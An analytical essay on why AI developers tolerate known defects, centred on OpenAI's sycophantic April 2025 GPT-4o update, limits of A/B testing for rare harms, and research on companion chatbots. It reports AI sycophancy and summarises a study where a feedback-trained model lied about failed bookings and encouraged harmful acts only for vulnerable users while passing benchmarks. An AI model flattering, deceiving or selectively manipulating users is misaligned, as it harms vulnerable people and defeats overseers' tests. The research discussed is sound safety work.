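An early release loses money on average, and because the test is perfect, the developers learn nothing from the release that they couldn't learn by waiting. As a group, they would do best if both waited. But each is better off releasing now whatever the other does, so both release, and each expects $5 million less than if both had waited.

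Better liability rules would not have prevented this. Suppose a safe system is worth $200 million a period to consumers, a disaster costs society $300 million, and the developers already pay the correct share of the harm, which is a third. A monopolist would wait, as would two developers that maximised their joint profit, and waiting is also best for society. Two competitors would release instead, reducing society's expected gain from $135 million to $105 million.

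If the first mover keeps only 70% of the market, neither developer wants to go first, because releasing early alone brings in $21.5 million, slightly less than the $22.5 million each gets if both wait. But a developer that expects the other to release early gets $17.5 million by doing the same and only $13.5 million by waiting. Both may wait or both may rush, depending on what each expects of the other. Choi and colleagues call the rush a race driven by the fear of missing out. At 60%, waiting is better whatever the other developer does, so the race disappears.

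Competition can also delay a release that would benefit everyone. When two systems are alike and private tests are poor, a developer can learn about its own system by watching a rival's release. Suppose the chance of danger is 60%, the test catches three-quarters of unsafe systems, and the first mover keeps 55% of the market. Together, the developers would earn $20 million if they released now and $13.75 million if they waited. If they again bear a third of the harm, society would also prefer the release. But neither developer goes first, because one that releases alone expects only $2 million, while the one that watches expects $18 million.

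In the model, a race is more likely when the first-mover advantage is large or the developers' systems are similar. Choi and colleagues suggest that liability can align the developers' joint interest with society's. To stop developers from undercutting that joint interest, governments could weaken the first-mover advantage or encourage more varied systems, and regulate releases directly if that isn't enough.

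The model is about when to release a system, not whether to repair it. Its developers are identical and can't spend money to make their systems safer, and its customers would notice any defect. It shows that competition can do damage even without ordinary neglect, but not how often this happens.

### Everybody or nobody

Testing whether a developer tolerates a defect because of competition requires comparing what happens if every developer fixes it with what happens if none does. It may help to imagine the developer voting on a rule that would bind the whole industry, itself included. If the rule bound only its rivals, a developer that kept flattering its users would attract the rivals' customers and have even more reason to keep the defect.

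The developer that bears 10% of the harm would vote for the rule, which costs it $9 million and saves it $10 million. The developer that bears 5% would vote against it. Its executives could truthfully complain that it might lose $36 million of profit to rivals if it acted alone, but it would keep the defect even without rivals, so this is ordinary neglect. Now suppose a court ruling doubles its share of the harm to 10%. It would then vote for the rule, but it still does nothing as long as its rivals keep the defect. Its inaction is now competitive tolerance, although neither the product nor the developer's behaviour has changed.

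The vote is informative only about defects that are worth fixing. Leaving the earlier $8 million defect in place is justified acceptance, no matter how strong the competition is.

Triage can therefore be both rational for the company and an instance of competitive tolerance. It is rational given what rivals are doing, since no sensible board would spend $45 million to avoid a $10 million loss. It is competitive tolerance because the company would choose differently if it and its rivals all had to act together. Showing that the company calculated correctly does not answer the tolerated-failure pessimist, who never claimed that companies miscalculate.

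Companies with the same defect can deserve different verdicts. An established company with a lot to lose in court might vote for the rule, while a start-up with too few assets to pay damages votes against it. The established company's inaction would then be competitive tolerance, and the start-up's would be ordinary neglect. The start-up's neglect might also be what keeps the established company from acting.

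A unanimous vote in favour would not be enough to make a voluntary agreement work. Askell and colleagues list five things that help companies cooperate: trust, large shared gains, small losses for a company that cooperates while others don't, small gains for one that cheats, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates. The running example falls short on most of these. Each company gains just $1 million if they all make the fix, and a company that keeps its promise while the others break theirs loses $36 million of profit to them. A developer could therefore sincerely want the whole industry to fix a defect and still leave its own unfixed year after year.

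## Why do a developer's tests miss harm to a small share of users?

The calculations so far assume that the developer knows how much harm a defect does. But the developer has to estimate this from tests, and most tests measure how well a product suits its users on average. A defect that mildly pleases nearly everyone and badly hurts a few people can look like an improvement in these tests. The best-documented example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

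### The April 2025 update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's post-mortem on its April update. After a model's initial training, OpenAI refines it by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

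Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the model's personality and of skills such as maths and coding. It also ran safety evaluations, which dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered subjects such as suicide and health. Expert staff talked to the model, which the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old one. None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

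The automated evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few people's impressions. OpenAI launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

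Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. Four of them said that people in the A/B test preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. These accounts could both be true if the team's worry never reached the formal review. If it did reach the people who approved the launch, they accepted a risk they had been told about.

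The software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the testers (Willison (2025), *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as the post-mortem). Lambert (2025), who writes about how companies train models, was more forgiving in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. He estimated that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release, and pointed out that engineers habitually trust a measurement over a gut feeling. He also rejected a theory popular among his colleagues, that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose.

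OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results are good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) observed that OpenAI had published only summaries of its technical fixes and had not arranged for anyone else to verify them.

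### Rare harms in an A/B test

Suppose 1 in 10,000 users of a chatbot has a mental health crisis in a given week, and a defect raises this to 2 in 10,000. The developer tests the defective version for a week with 50,000 users in each arm of the trial.

| | Crises with the old version | Crises with the defective version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected in the test (50,000 users in each arm) | 5 | 10 | 5 |
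| Expected among one billion weekly users | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |

The test would probably not settle whether the defective version is less safe than the old one. If the versions were equally safe and 15 crises occurred, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 about 30% of the time. Even though the defect doubles the risk, in about one test out of eight there would be no more crises with the defective version than with the old one. After the launch, the defect adds 100,000 crises a week.

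A larger test would help, but the developer would need about 235,000 users in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level. OpenAI could easily have found that many, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the rollback.

But a larger test detects crises only if somebody counts them. OpenAI's A/B test recorded ratings and usage. Suppose the defective version raises approval by one percentage point because most people enjoy it, and each additional person in crisis switches from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down. Those people lower approval by only a hundredth of a point, so the defective version still scores higher. Adding users would only make the estimate of that higher score more precise.

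According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Later in 2025, it examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI could therefore count such cases once it decided to, though the estimate doesn't measure how many of these users the chatbot had harmed.

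Some harm also takes longer to develop than a test lasts. Allan Brooks's delusion lasted about three weeks, and for most of that time his usage would have looked like that of an unusually loyal customer.

A small test is more likely to detect harm if the developer runs it on the people most at risk. If every crisis in the example occurs among the most vulnerable 1% of users, the defect raises their weekly risk from 1% to 2%, and about 2,300 of them in each arm would be enough to detect it. But it would be hard to defend recruiting vulnerable people to try a product that may harm them. Developers usually test with simulated users instead, which puts no one at risk, but a simulated user may not behave like a real person in a crisis.

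### How training on approval can concentrate harm

A defect could harm vulnerable users most simply because they are vulnerable. Training a model on approval can make this worse by teaching it to treat those users differently.

Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's advice. Ninety-eight approve only of sound advice, and two approve only when the chatbot encourages something self-destructive. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals, but one that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it approves of gets all 100. Training can push a model towards this even if nobody intends it, as long as the conversation contains some clue about which kind of person is asking.

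*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this would happen. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave feedback. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. They did this in four settings: therapy-like talk, travel booking, advice about risky choices, and politics.

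Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, where the software failed and the user could not see the error, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, where the simulated users wanted to do something harmful and rewarded support for it, the model learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use.

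In those experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval, and made the others prefer good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful wishes and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

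Standard tests did not reveal the change, as the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should have tested for sycophancy, but also asked what the tests would have shown. The experiment gives some reason for his doubt, because an average over typical prompts can miss behaviour that only unusual users trigger.

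The remedies sometimes backfired. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harm in therapy-like conversations but made the model look better on the benchmarks. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking setting, it stopped the lies, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to spot.

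The study's weakness is that its users were simulations written to be exploitable. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) partly addresses this by describing a live product that trained on "Love Reactions", a form of positive feedback from users. Across ten past updates, the predicted rate of these reactions correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate. The paper warns that using this signal alone would over-reward a positive tone, and recommends combining it with checks on safety and factual accuracy.

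Real people sometimes approve of conversations that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to study 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's grasp of reality. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, judgements or actions received more approval than average. Sharma and colleagues usually couldn't see whether anyone came to harm, and they didn't test whether Claude had learned to single out such users. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, so it's unclear what people liked.

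In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined three collections of human choices between chatbot answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer by only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and often when agreement was appropriate. The collections differed most where the user was wrong. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, visitors to an open ranking site favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable one. A developer can therefore reduce the reward for flattery by choosing whose ratings to use, and the free ratings from its own customers may be among the worst for this purpose.

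Bhattacharjee and colleagues also gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the question. This raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points without any further training.

### Room for only a few fixes

In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded on 4 December 2025, Rohin Shah gave perhaps the best argument that developers cannot avoid triaging the harms they find. Shah now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, but he was speaking for himself. His optimism in 2019 rested partly on developers correcting their mistakes.

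A single model such as Google's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, including following instructions, being safe, running fast and speaking many languages. A change that improves one of these can damage others in ways nobody anticipated, so each change needs a lot of checking. Many things would improve safety, he said, but the company can do "only a few" at a time. He advised outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic, even though he believes they care, because everybody there is busy and any proposal has to come with evidence that it won't break something else.

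Suppose a team can complete only two fixes before the next release, and three candidates would leave society better off by $200 million, $120 million and $85 million. The third, which fixes the $100 million defect in the running example, is well worth making, but the team is right to leave it for later. An outsider who looks only at that defect would mistake the delay for neglect.

The GPT-4o rollback shows how the constraints interact. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding, which came in the same set of weights as the flattery.

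Still, the argument justifies having a queue of fixes, but not the order they are in. A company that ranks fixes by its own losses may put the $85 million fix last for reasons unrelated to engineering. The length of the queue is also partly a choice, because a company can hire more software engineers. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, summarises the bottleneck on Shah's team as implementation, which has increased its need for such engineers.

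Developers can fix some safety problems without changing the model. Shah said that it is easier to adjust filters outside the model that target particular prompts, though he acknowledged that filters can't solve everything. Adjusting filters is quick, but it resembles the "hack around it" approach that in 2019 he hoped developers would avoid.

Shah's argument is also about changing a model. Testing for sycophancy doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't make Gemini worse at Portuguese. Testing does take time, and Shah said that companies keep launch schedules as short as they can, which leaves little time for any test that must finish before a launch. For that reason he would run many tests of dangerous capabilities separately from launches. But he made an exception for a model's tendency to behave badly, because small changes in training can alter it a great deal between versions. Google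 DeepMind tests before every launch for behaviour such as helping to write suicide notes, and will not launch if the results are bad enough. Sycophancy is the same kind of tendency, so even Shah's case for triage does not justify launching the April update without testing for it.

### A duty to find out

A developer may have little reason to pay for such a test. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that its chatbot has the $100 million defect, and a $200,000 test would show for certain whether it does. Fixing the defect would leave society $85 million better off, so the test is worth about $4.3 million to society. The developer that bears 10% of the harm and has no rivals would gain only $1 million from the fix, so the test is worth $50,000 to it. It doesn't run the test, even though it would fix the defect if it knew about it. If the developer bore 5% of the harm, the test would be worth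 nothing to it, because it wouldn't fix the defect even if the test found it.

The philosopher Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers owe users an investigation anyway. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has undertaken to act in another person's interest and has discretion over things that matter greatly to that person. Lange thinks a developer can become one through the way it designs an assistant. An assistant that presents itself as attentive and concerned invites people to rely on it, and over months they tell it more and depend on it more. Users can't see the training data or the monitoring systems, and someone reading one reply at a time may not notice a slow drift into delusion. The developer can look for that pattern across many conversations.

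Lange derives an "obligation to know" from this. A developer breaches its duty of care if it could detect an accumulating harm but doesn't, whether or not it could have prevented the harm. The duty extends only to reasonable inquiry, but Lange would not let the developer alone decide what is reasonable. If the developer says monitoring would cost too much, independent reviewers should be able to examine its systems and cost estimates and publish what they find.

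Lange argues that a developer who relies on satisfaction ratings that poorly reflect users' interests is at first failing in competence. This can become disloyalty if the developer knows the ratings are misleading but doesn't fix the problem because doing so would reduce engagement.

Whether chatbot companies are fiduciaries is open to dispute. Lange notes that critics of similar proposals for digital platforms doubt that anyone could enforce such duties at scale, and fear that the label would displace stronger regulation. Monitoring also intrudes on the people it protects, since a company can't look for signs of psychosis without observing intimate conversations more closely. But the argument is right that if developers were responsible only for what they know, they could escape responsibility by not looking.

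Postponing a known fix can also make it more expensive. The 2026 paper *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* adapts the programmers' idea of technical debt, the future cost of taking shortcuts now. It defines safety debt as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between a system's current safety approach and the one it needs. This debt is harder to manage than ordinary technical debt because a system's capabilities and uses change unpredictably, closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem, and adversaries or AI systems themselves may exploit the gap in the meantime.

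Users' attachment to a sycophantic model can add to the safety debt. When OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users told the company they felt they had lost a friend. This loss to users, which is part of V in the decision rule, had probably grown while the flattering model was in service. Taking on safety debt can still be sensible if a better fix is coming, and GPT-5 was a better fix than going back to an old model. But *Position* points out that the harms of safety debt fall largely on third parties, unlike the interest on an ordinary loan, which the borrower pays.

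### Undetected or tolerated?

Better tests can reveal a defect that nobody has noticed, but they don't remove one that the developer knows about and keeps. The GPT-4o episode involved both kinds. OpenAI had not measured how extreme the April version's flattery was, and withdrew it within days of finding out. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, then wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the version that OpenAI had just restored. From that point, OpenAI was knowingly tolerating a defect, whether for good reasons, to save money or to keep up with rivals.

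The harm to vulnerable people is harder to classify, because OpenAI wasn't counting it but had received warnings. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher who had raised concerns about emotionally vulnerable users in 2020, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them, and Altman asked colleagues to investigate.

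Choosing not to measure a harm amounts to tolerating it when the developer has good reason to suspect it, could check for it with modest effort, and decides to spend the time on something else. It would be unfair to say the same of every unmeasured defect, because no developer can test for everything and any missing test looks obvious in hindsight. Before the April launch, OpenAI had published rules against sycophancy in its models, and its staff had discussed the risk for a while. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and OpenAI was working on one but hadn't finished it. In effect, OpenAI had given the test low priority. At that stage it was tolerating a risk of unknown size, which is less damning than accepting a harm it had already measured.

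A developer that doesn't look for failures can end up with the outcome that tolerated-failure pessimists expect, even if nobody saw a failure and accepted it. This is also a problem for Rohin Shah's hope that developers will learn from failures they survive, because they learn only from the ones they notice. OpenAI noticed the April defect quickly because the flattery was absurd enough for users to mock it, but the users who believed the flattery had no reason to complain.

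## What do companion chatbots cost vulnerable users, and what do they give them?

A companion chatbot is one designed for, or widely used for, friendship, romance or emotional support. Character.AI and Replika offer such companions, but many people use a general assistant for the same purposes. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of them had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. The social stakes of a defect like sycophancy therefore depend largely on how it affects ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI has published some figures about them.

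### Counting users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what share of the people active in a given week showed signs of three kinds of trouble. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, which gives these numbers of people:

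| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them twice.

All three figures are uncertain. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, and when a condition is this rare, even a small error rate can greatly inflate the count. If the detector wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the users who had no signs of psychosis or mania, about 400,000 of the 560,000 people counted would be false alarms. The detector must also miss people who never mention their symptoms to the chatbot.

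Even a perfect count of vulnerable users wouldn't measure harm. People with psychosis or suicidal thoughts use ChatGPT because nearly everybody does. Of the 1.2 million who seemed to be planning suicide, ChatGPT may have helped some, made no difference to others and pushed some closer to it. The count would be the same however many people were in each group. It could even rise because ChatGPT was improving, if distressed people heard that it helped and started using it.

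Estimating harm from prevalence requires knowing how often the chatbot responds badly and what happens to the person afterwards. OpenAI has measured part of the first. It worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve GPT-5, and estimated that, compared with the August 2025 version, replies falling short of its standards became 65% rarer in conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide, and about 80% rarer in those about emotional reliance. But it did not publish the starting rates. If the August version had responded badly to 5% of the suicidal users, for example, the update would have spared 39,000 people a bad reply each week.

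OpenAI also tested the models on conversations chosen because models tend to fail at them. On the mental health set, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%. These figures don't measure performance in ordinary use, and the clinicians who graded the replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Still, OpenAI made these large improvements within months and without withdrawing the product, which suggests that much of the bad behaviour was fixable.

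### What the trials found

In the best-known trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

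Over the four weeks, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could explain either change. The differences between the randomly assigned groups were tiny. On a loneliness scale that runs from 1 to 4, people who used voice ended about 0.03 to 0.04 lower than those who typed, after adjusting for time spent using the chatbot. People given personal topics ended about 0.03 higher than those who chose their own, but were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

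Critics of chatbots often cite the finding that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but someone whose month went badly could still have both talked more and felt worse. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, lists the questions registered in advance, which concerned voices and topics rather than time spent.

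The trial also provides little evidence about extreme use. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. By contrast, Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours during his delusion.

Kirk and colleagues ran a larger trial, in which 2,028 adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They made the versions by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, or subtracting it, at different strengths.

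Warmth had no discernible effect on people's emotional health. The estimate was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another, and psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small. The warm versions slightly improved people's mood just after a conversation, but this effect faded over the month.

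The topic mattered a little more. People who talked about their emotions and personal lives for a month ended 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues found no difference when they compared the emotional group with a separate group who had chatted only once, though this comparison is weaker evidence because it wasn't randomised. They suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct damage but took up time that could have been better spent.

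Attachment grew even though well-being didn't. On a 100-point scale, the warm versions made people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. By the end of the month, 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the warm version was combined with emotional conversations. The pattern is based on people's ratings and isn't a diagnosis, and nobody knows how often it turns into anything worse.

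In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. A developer that relied on first impressions when testing would overestimate how much its users value warmth.

### Bad advice for ordinary people

Sycophancy has clearer effects than warmth. Besides the experiment on real quarrels described earlier, Cheng and colleagues ran two in which people imagined themselves in a dispute where most outsiders thought they were in the wrong. The three experiments had 2,405 participants. In the imagined disputes, a sycophantic reply made people 43% to 62% surer that they were right and 21% to 28% less willing to make amends. In real quarrels, a sycophantic chatbot made people about one point surer and half a point less willing to make amends, on seven-point scales. These effects were smaller, presumably because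 people already have firm views about their real quarrels.

The effects held when Cheng and colleagues accounted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so the harm isn't limited to vulnerable people. But in these experiments they measured it right after one conversation, and didn't test whether it wears off by the next morning or builds up over months of such conversations.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings, an obvious and inexpensive remedy, with 2,800 participants who discussed a real dispute with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner saying that it was an AI, some a warning about sycophancy, and some a warning that also described the harm sycophancy does. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it swayed them, which is evidence against relying on informed users to protect themselves.

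### A year with Character.AI

Four weeks may be too short for harm or benefit to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with their chatbots at the start tended to stay involved, and those more involved at the end reported lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for most of the link between involvement and lower well-being.

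The associations were small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations for each standard deviation of earlier involvement. The study's design also makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Zhang and colleagues measured final chatbot use, time with other people and final well-being in the same survey, so a bereavement or a lost job could have affected all three. In addition, 63% of the original participants didn't come back. Heavy users, the people one would most want to hear from, were especially likely to drop out. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but acknowledge that the correction can't recover what the missing people would have reported.

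### Teenagers

The participants in all of these studies were adults. The evidence on teenagers comes mostly from surveys, which show how common a use is but not how it affects them.

*Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 American middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. More than one in ten talked to AI for companionship, and nearly a third used it for advice about relationships or problems. Those who used it for companionship or emotional support were lonelier, had poorer mental health and were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The foundation says this has "potentially profound implications", and it may, but the correlation would appear even if every conversation helped, because lonely and suicidal teenagers have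 more reason to look for somebody to talk to. The students also came from schools enrolled in the foundation's programmes, and those schools may not be typical.

Estimates of how many teenagers rely on AI vary with the question. Nearly three in five of the Jed Foundation's students had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely, though some of them may have been using it for something unrelated, such as homework. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026) describes a RAND survey in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for help with such feelings, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026) cites a Pew finding that 12% of American teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice.

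In the RAND survey, 92% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it at least somewhat helpful. According to HealthDay, the researchers warn that this may reflect flattery rather than the quality of the advice. Cheng and colleagues' results make that suspicion reasonable, although teenagers are sometimes right about what helps them. More worrying, 63% had told nobody, so a parent could hardly have stepped in.

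### What a death can establish

In early 2026 a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, had compiled 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions. Both figures come from *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima.

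A single case can prove that a defect exists. If conversation logs show a chatbot encouraging a suicidal person, a large trial isn't needed to establish that the product can do this. The logs can also show whether the behaviour was a lapse or continued for months, and whether safeguards activated when they should have.

They can't show that the person would otherwise have lived. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect. Many of them would have used it in their last weeks, and some would have told it how they felt.

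The cases also can't be used to estimate how common the harm is. Thirteen lawsuits could be nearly all the serious cases or a tiny fraction of them, since families may never see the logs or may not want to go to court. Most of the Human Line Project's cases involve GPT-4o. That model probably was worse than others, but it was also ChatGPT's default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), so most problems on ChatGPT during that time would have involved it.

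The same caution applies to claims that chatbots save lives. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt in April, and later helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. He can't know what he would have done without it, just as a bereaved family can't know what their relative would have done. But if the lawsuits count as evidence of harm, his account has to count as evidence of benefit.

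### What users gain

Experiments support at least a modest version of what Estrella describes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that talking to a companion chatbot temporarily relieves loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. Chatting with one worked better than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

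Some evidence also points to longer-lasting benefits. The review cites a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness-oriented companion improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who didn't get the app. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a preregistered randomised trial of a single chatbot session for people distressed by a breakup. The researchers aimed to recruit 220 people, and they report a sustained reduction in distress, measured a week later. The comparison group only filled in questionnaires, so some of the benefit could come from having any kind of conversation about the breakup. But this chatbot worked by helping people reframe their beliefs, which is nearly the opposite of sycophancy. If it still comforts people, then a chatbot doesn't have to agree with everything they say to comfort them.

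It isn't obvious how to reconcile these results with Kirk and colleagues, who found no lasting benefit from a month of use. Purpose-built tools may work better than a general chatbot that is merely friendly, or the relief may be real but short. Helping someone feel less alone for an evening is worth something even if a month of such evenings doesn't change their questionnaire answers.

The people who could gain the most from companion chatbots may also be the most at risk. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, concludes that the AI intensifies whatever emotional state a person brings to it, for better or worse. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that chatbots are useful to isolated people because they are always available, but that heavy and dependent use can displace human contact and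 deepen loneliness, particularly in those who had little human support to begin with. A developer therefore can't protect lonely users just by keeping them away, because that would deny the benefit to the people who need it most.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI has twice removed GPT-4o, a well-loved and harmful model, from ChatGPT. It first did so when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored the model for paying users within days because of protests. It removed the model again on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. These removals are probably the best available test of whether a company can over-correct.

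By then, only 0.1% of users used GPT-4o each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, calculated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, while the Journal estimated it could be hundreds of thousands. The share probably understates how many people wanted the model, because only subscribers could use it and they had to select it from a menu for every new chat.

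Users who wanted GPT-4o often described its loss as a bereavement. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the first removal, including some from people who had built their work around the model. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% expressed dependence on it as a tool. Many users were also angry that they had no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are not a random sample of users. Wu collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and found similar reasons for objecting, along with complaints that the newer models were no replacement.

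Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in Cambridge, told the Journal her GPT-4o persona had made her more confident and comfortable. She feared that removing the model could lead to suicides. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought most healthy people would be fine but some users might grieve as they would for a friend.

What users lost is less clear. They called the newer models cold and robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) assessed successive GPT models clinically and found that their empathy had not changed. Users may have missed GPT-4o's style, their history with it, or its tendency to agree with them, which was the defect.

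OpenAI explained publicly that its newer models had become warmer and offered more ways to adjust their personality, that nearly everyone had moved to them, and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people use. The announcement didn't mention harm, but people briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials also found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harmful outcomes. Sam Altman had been more direct in October 2025, when he called GPT-4o "a model that was causing some users harm that they really didn't want". At the same event, he promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for now.

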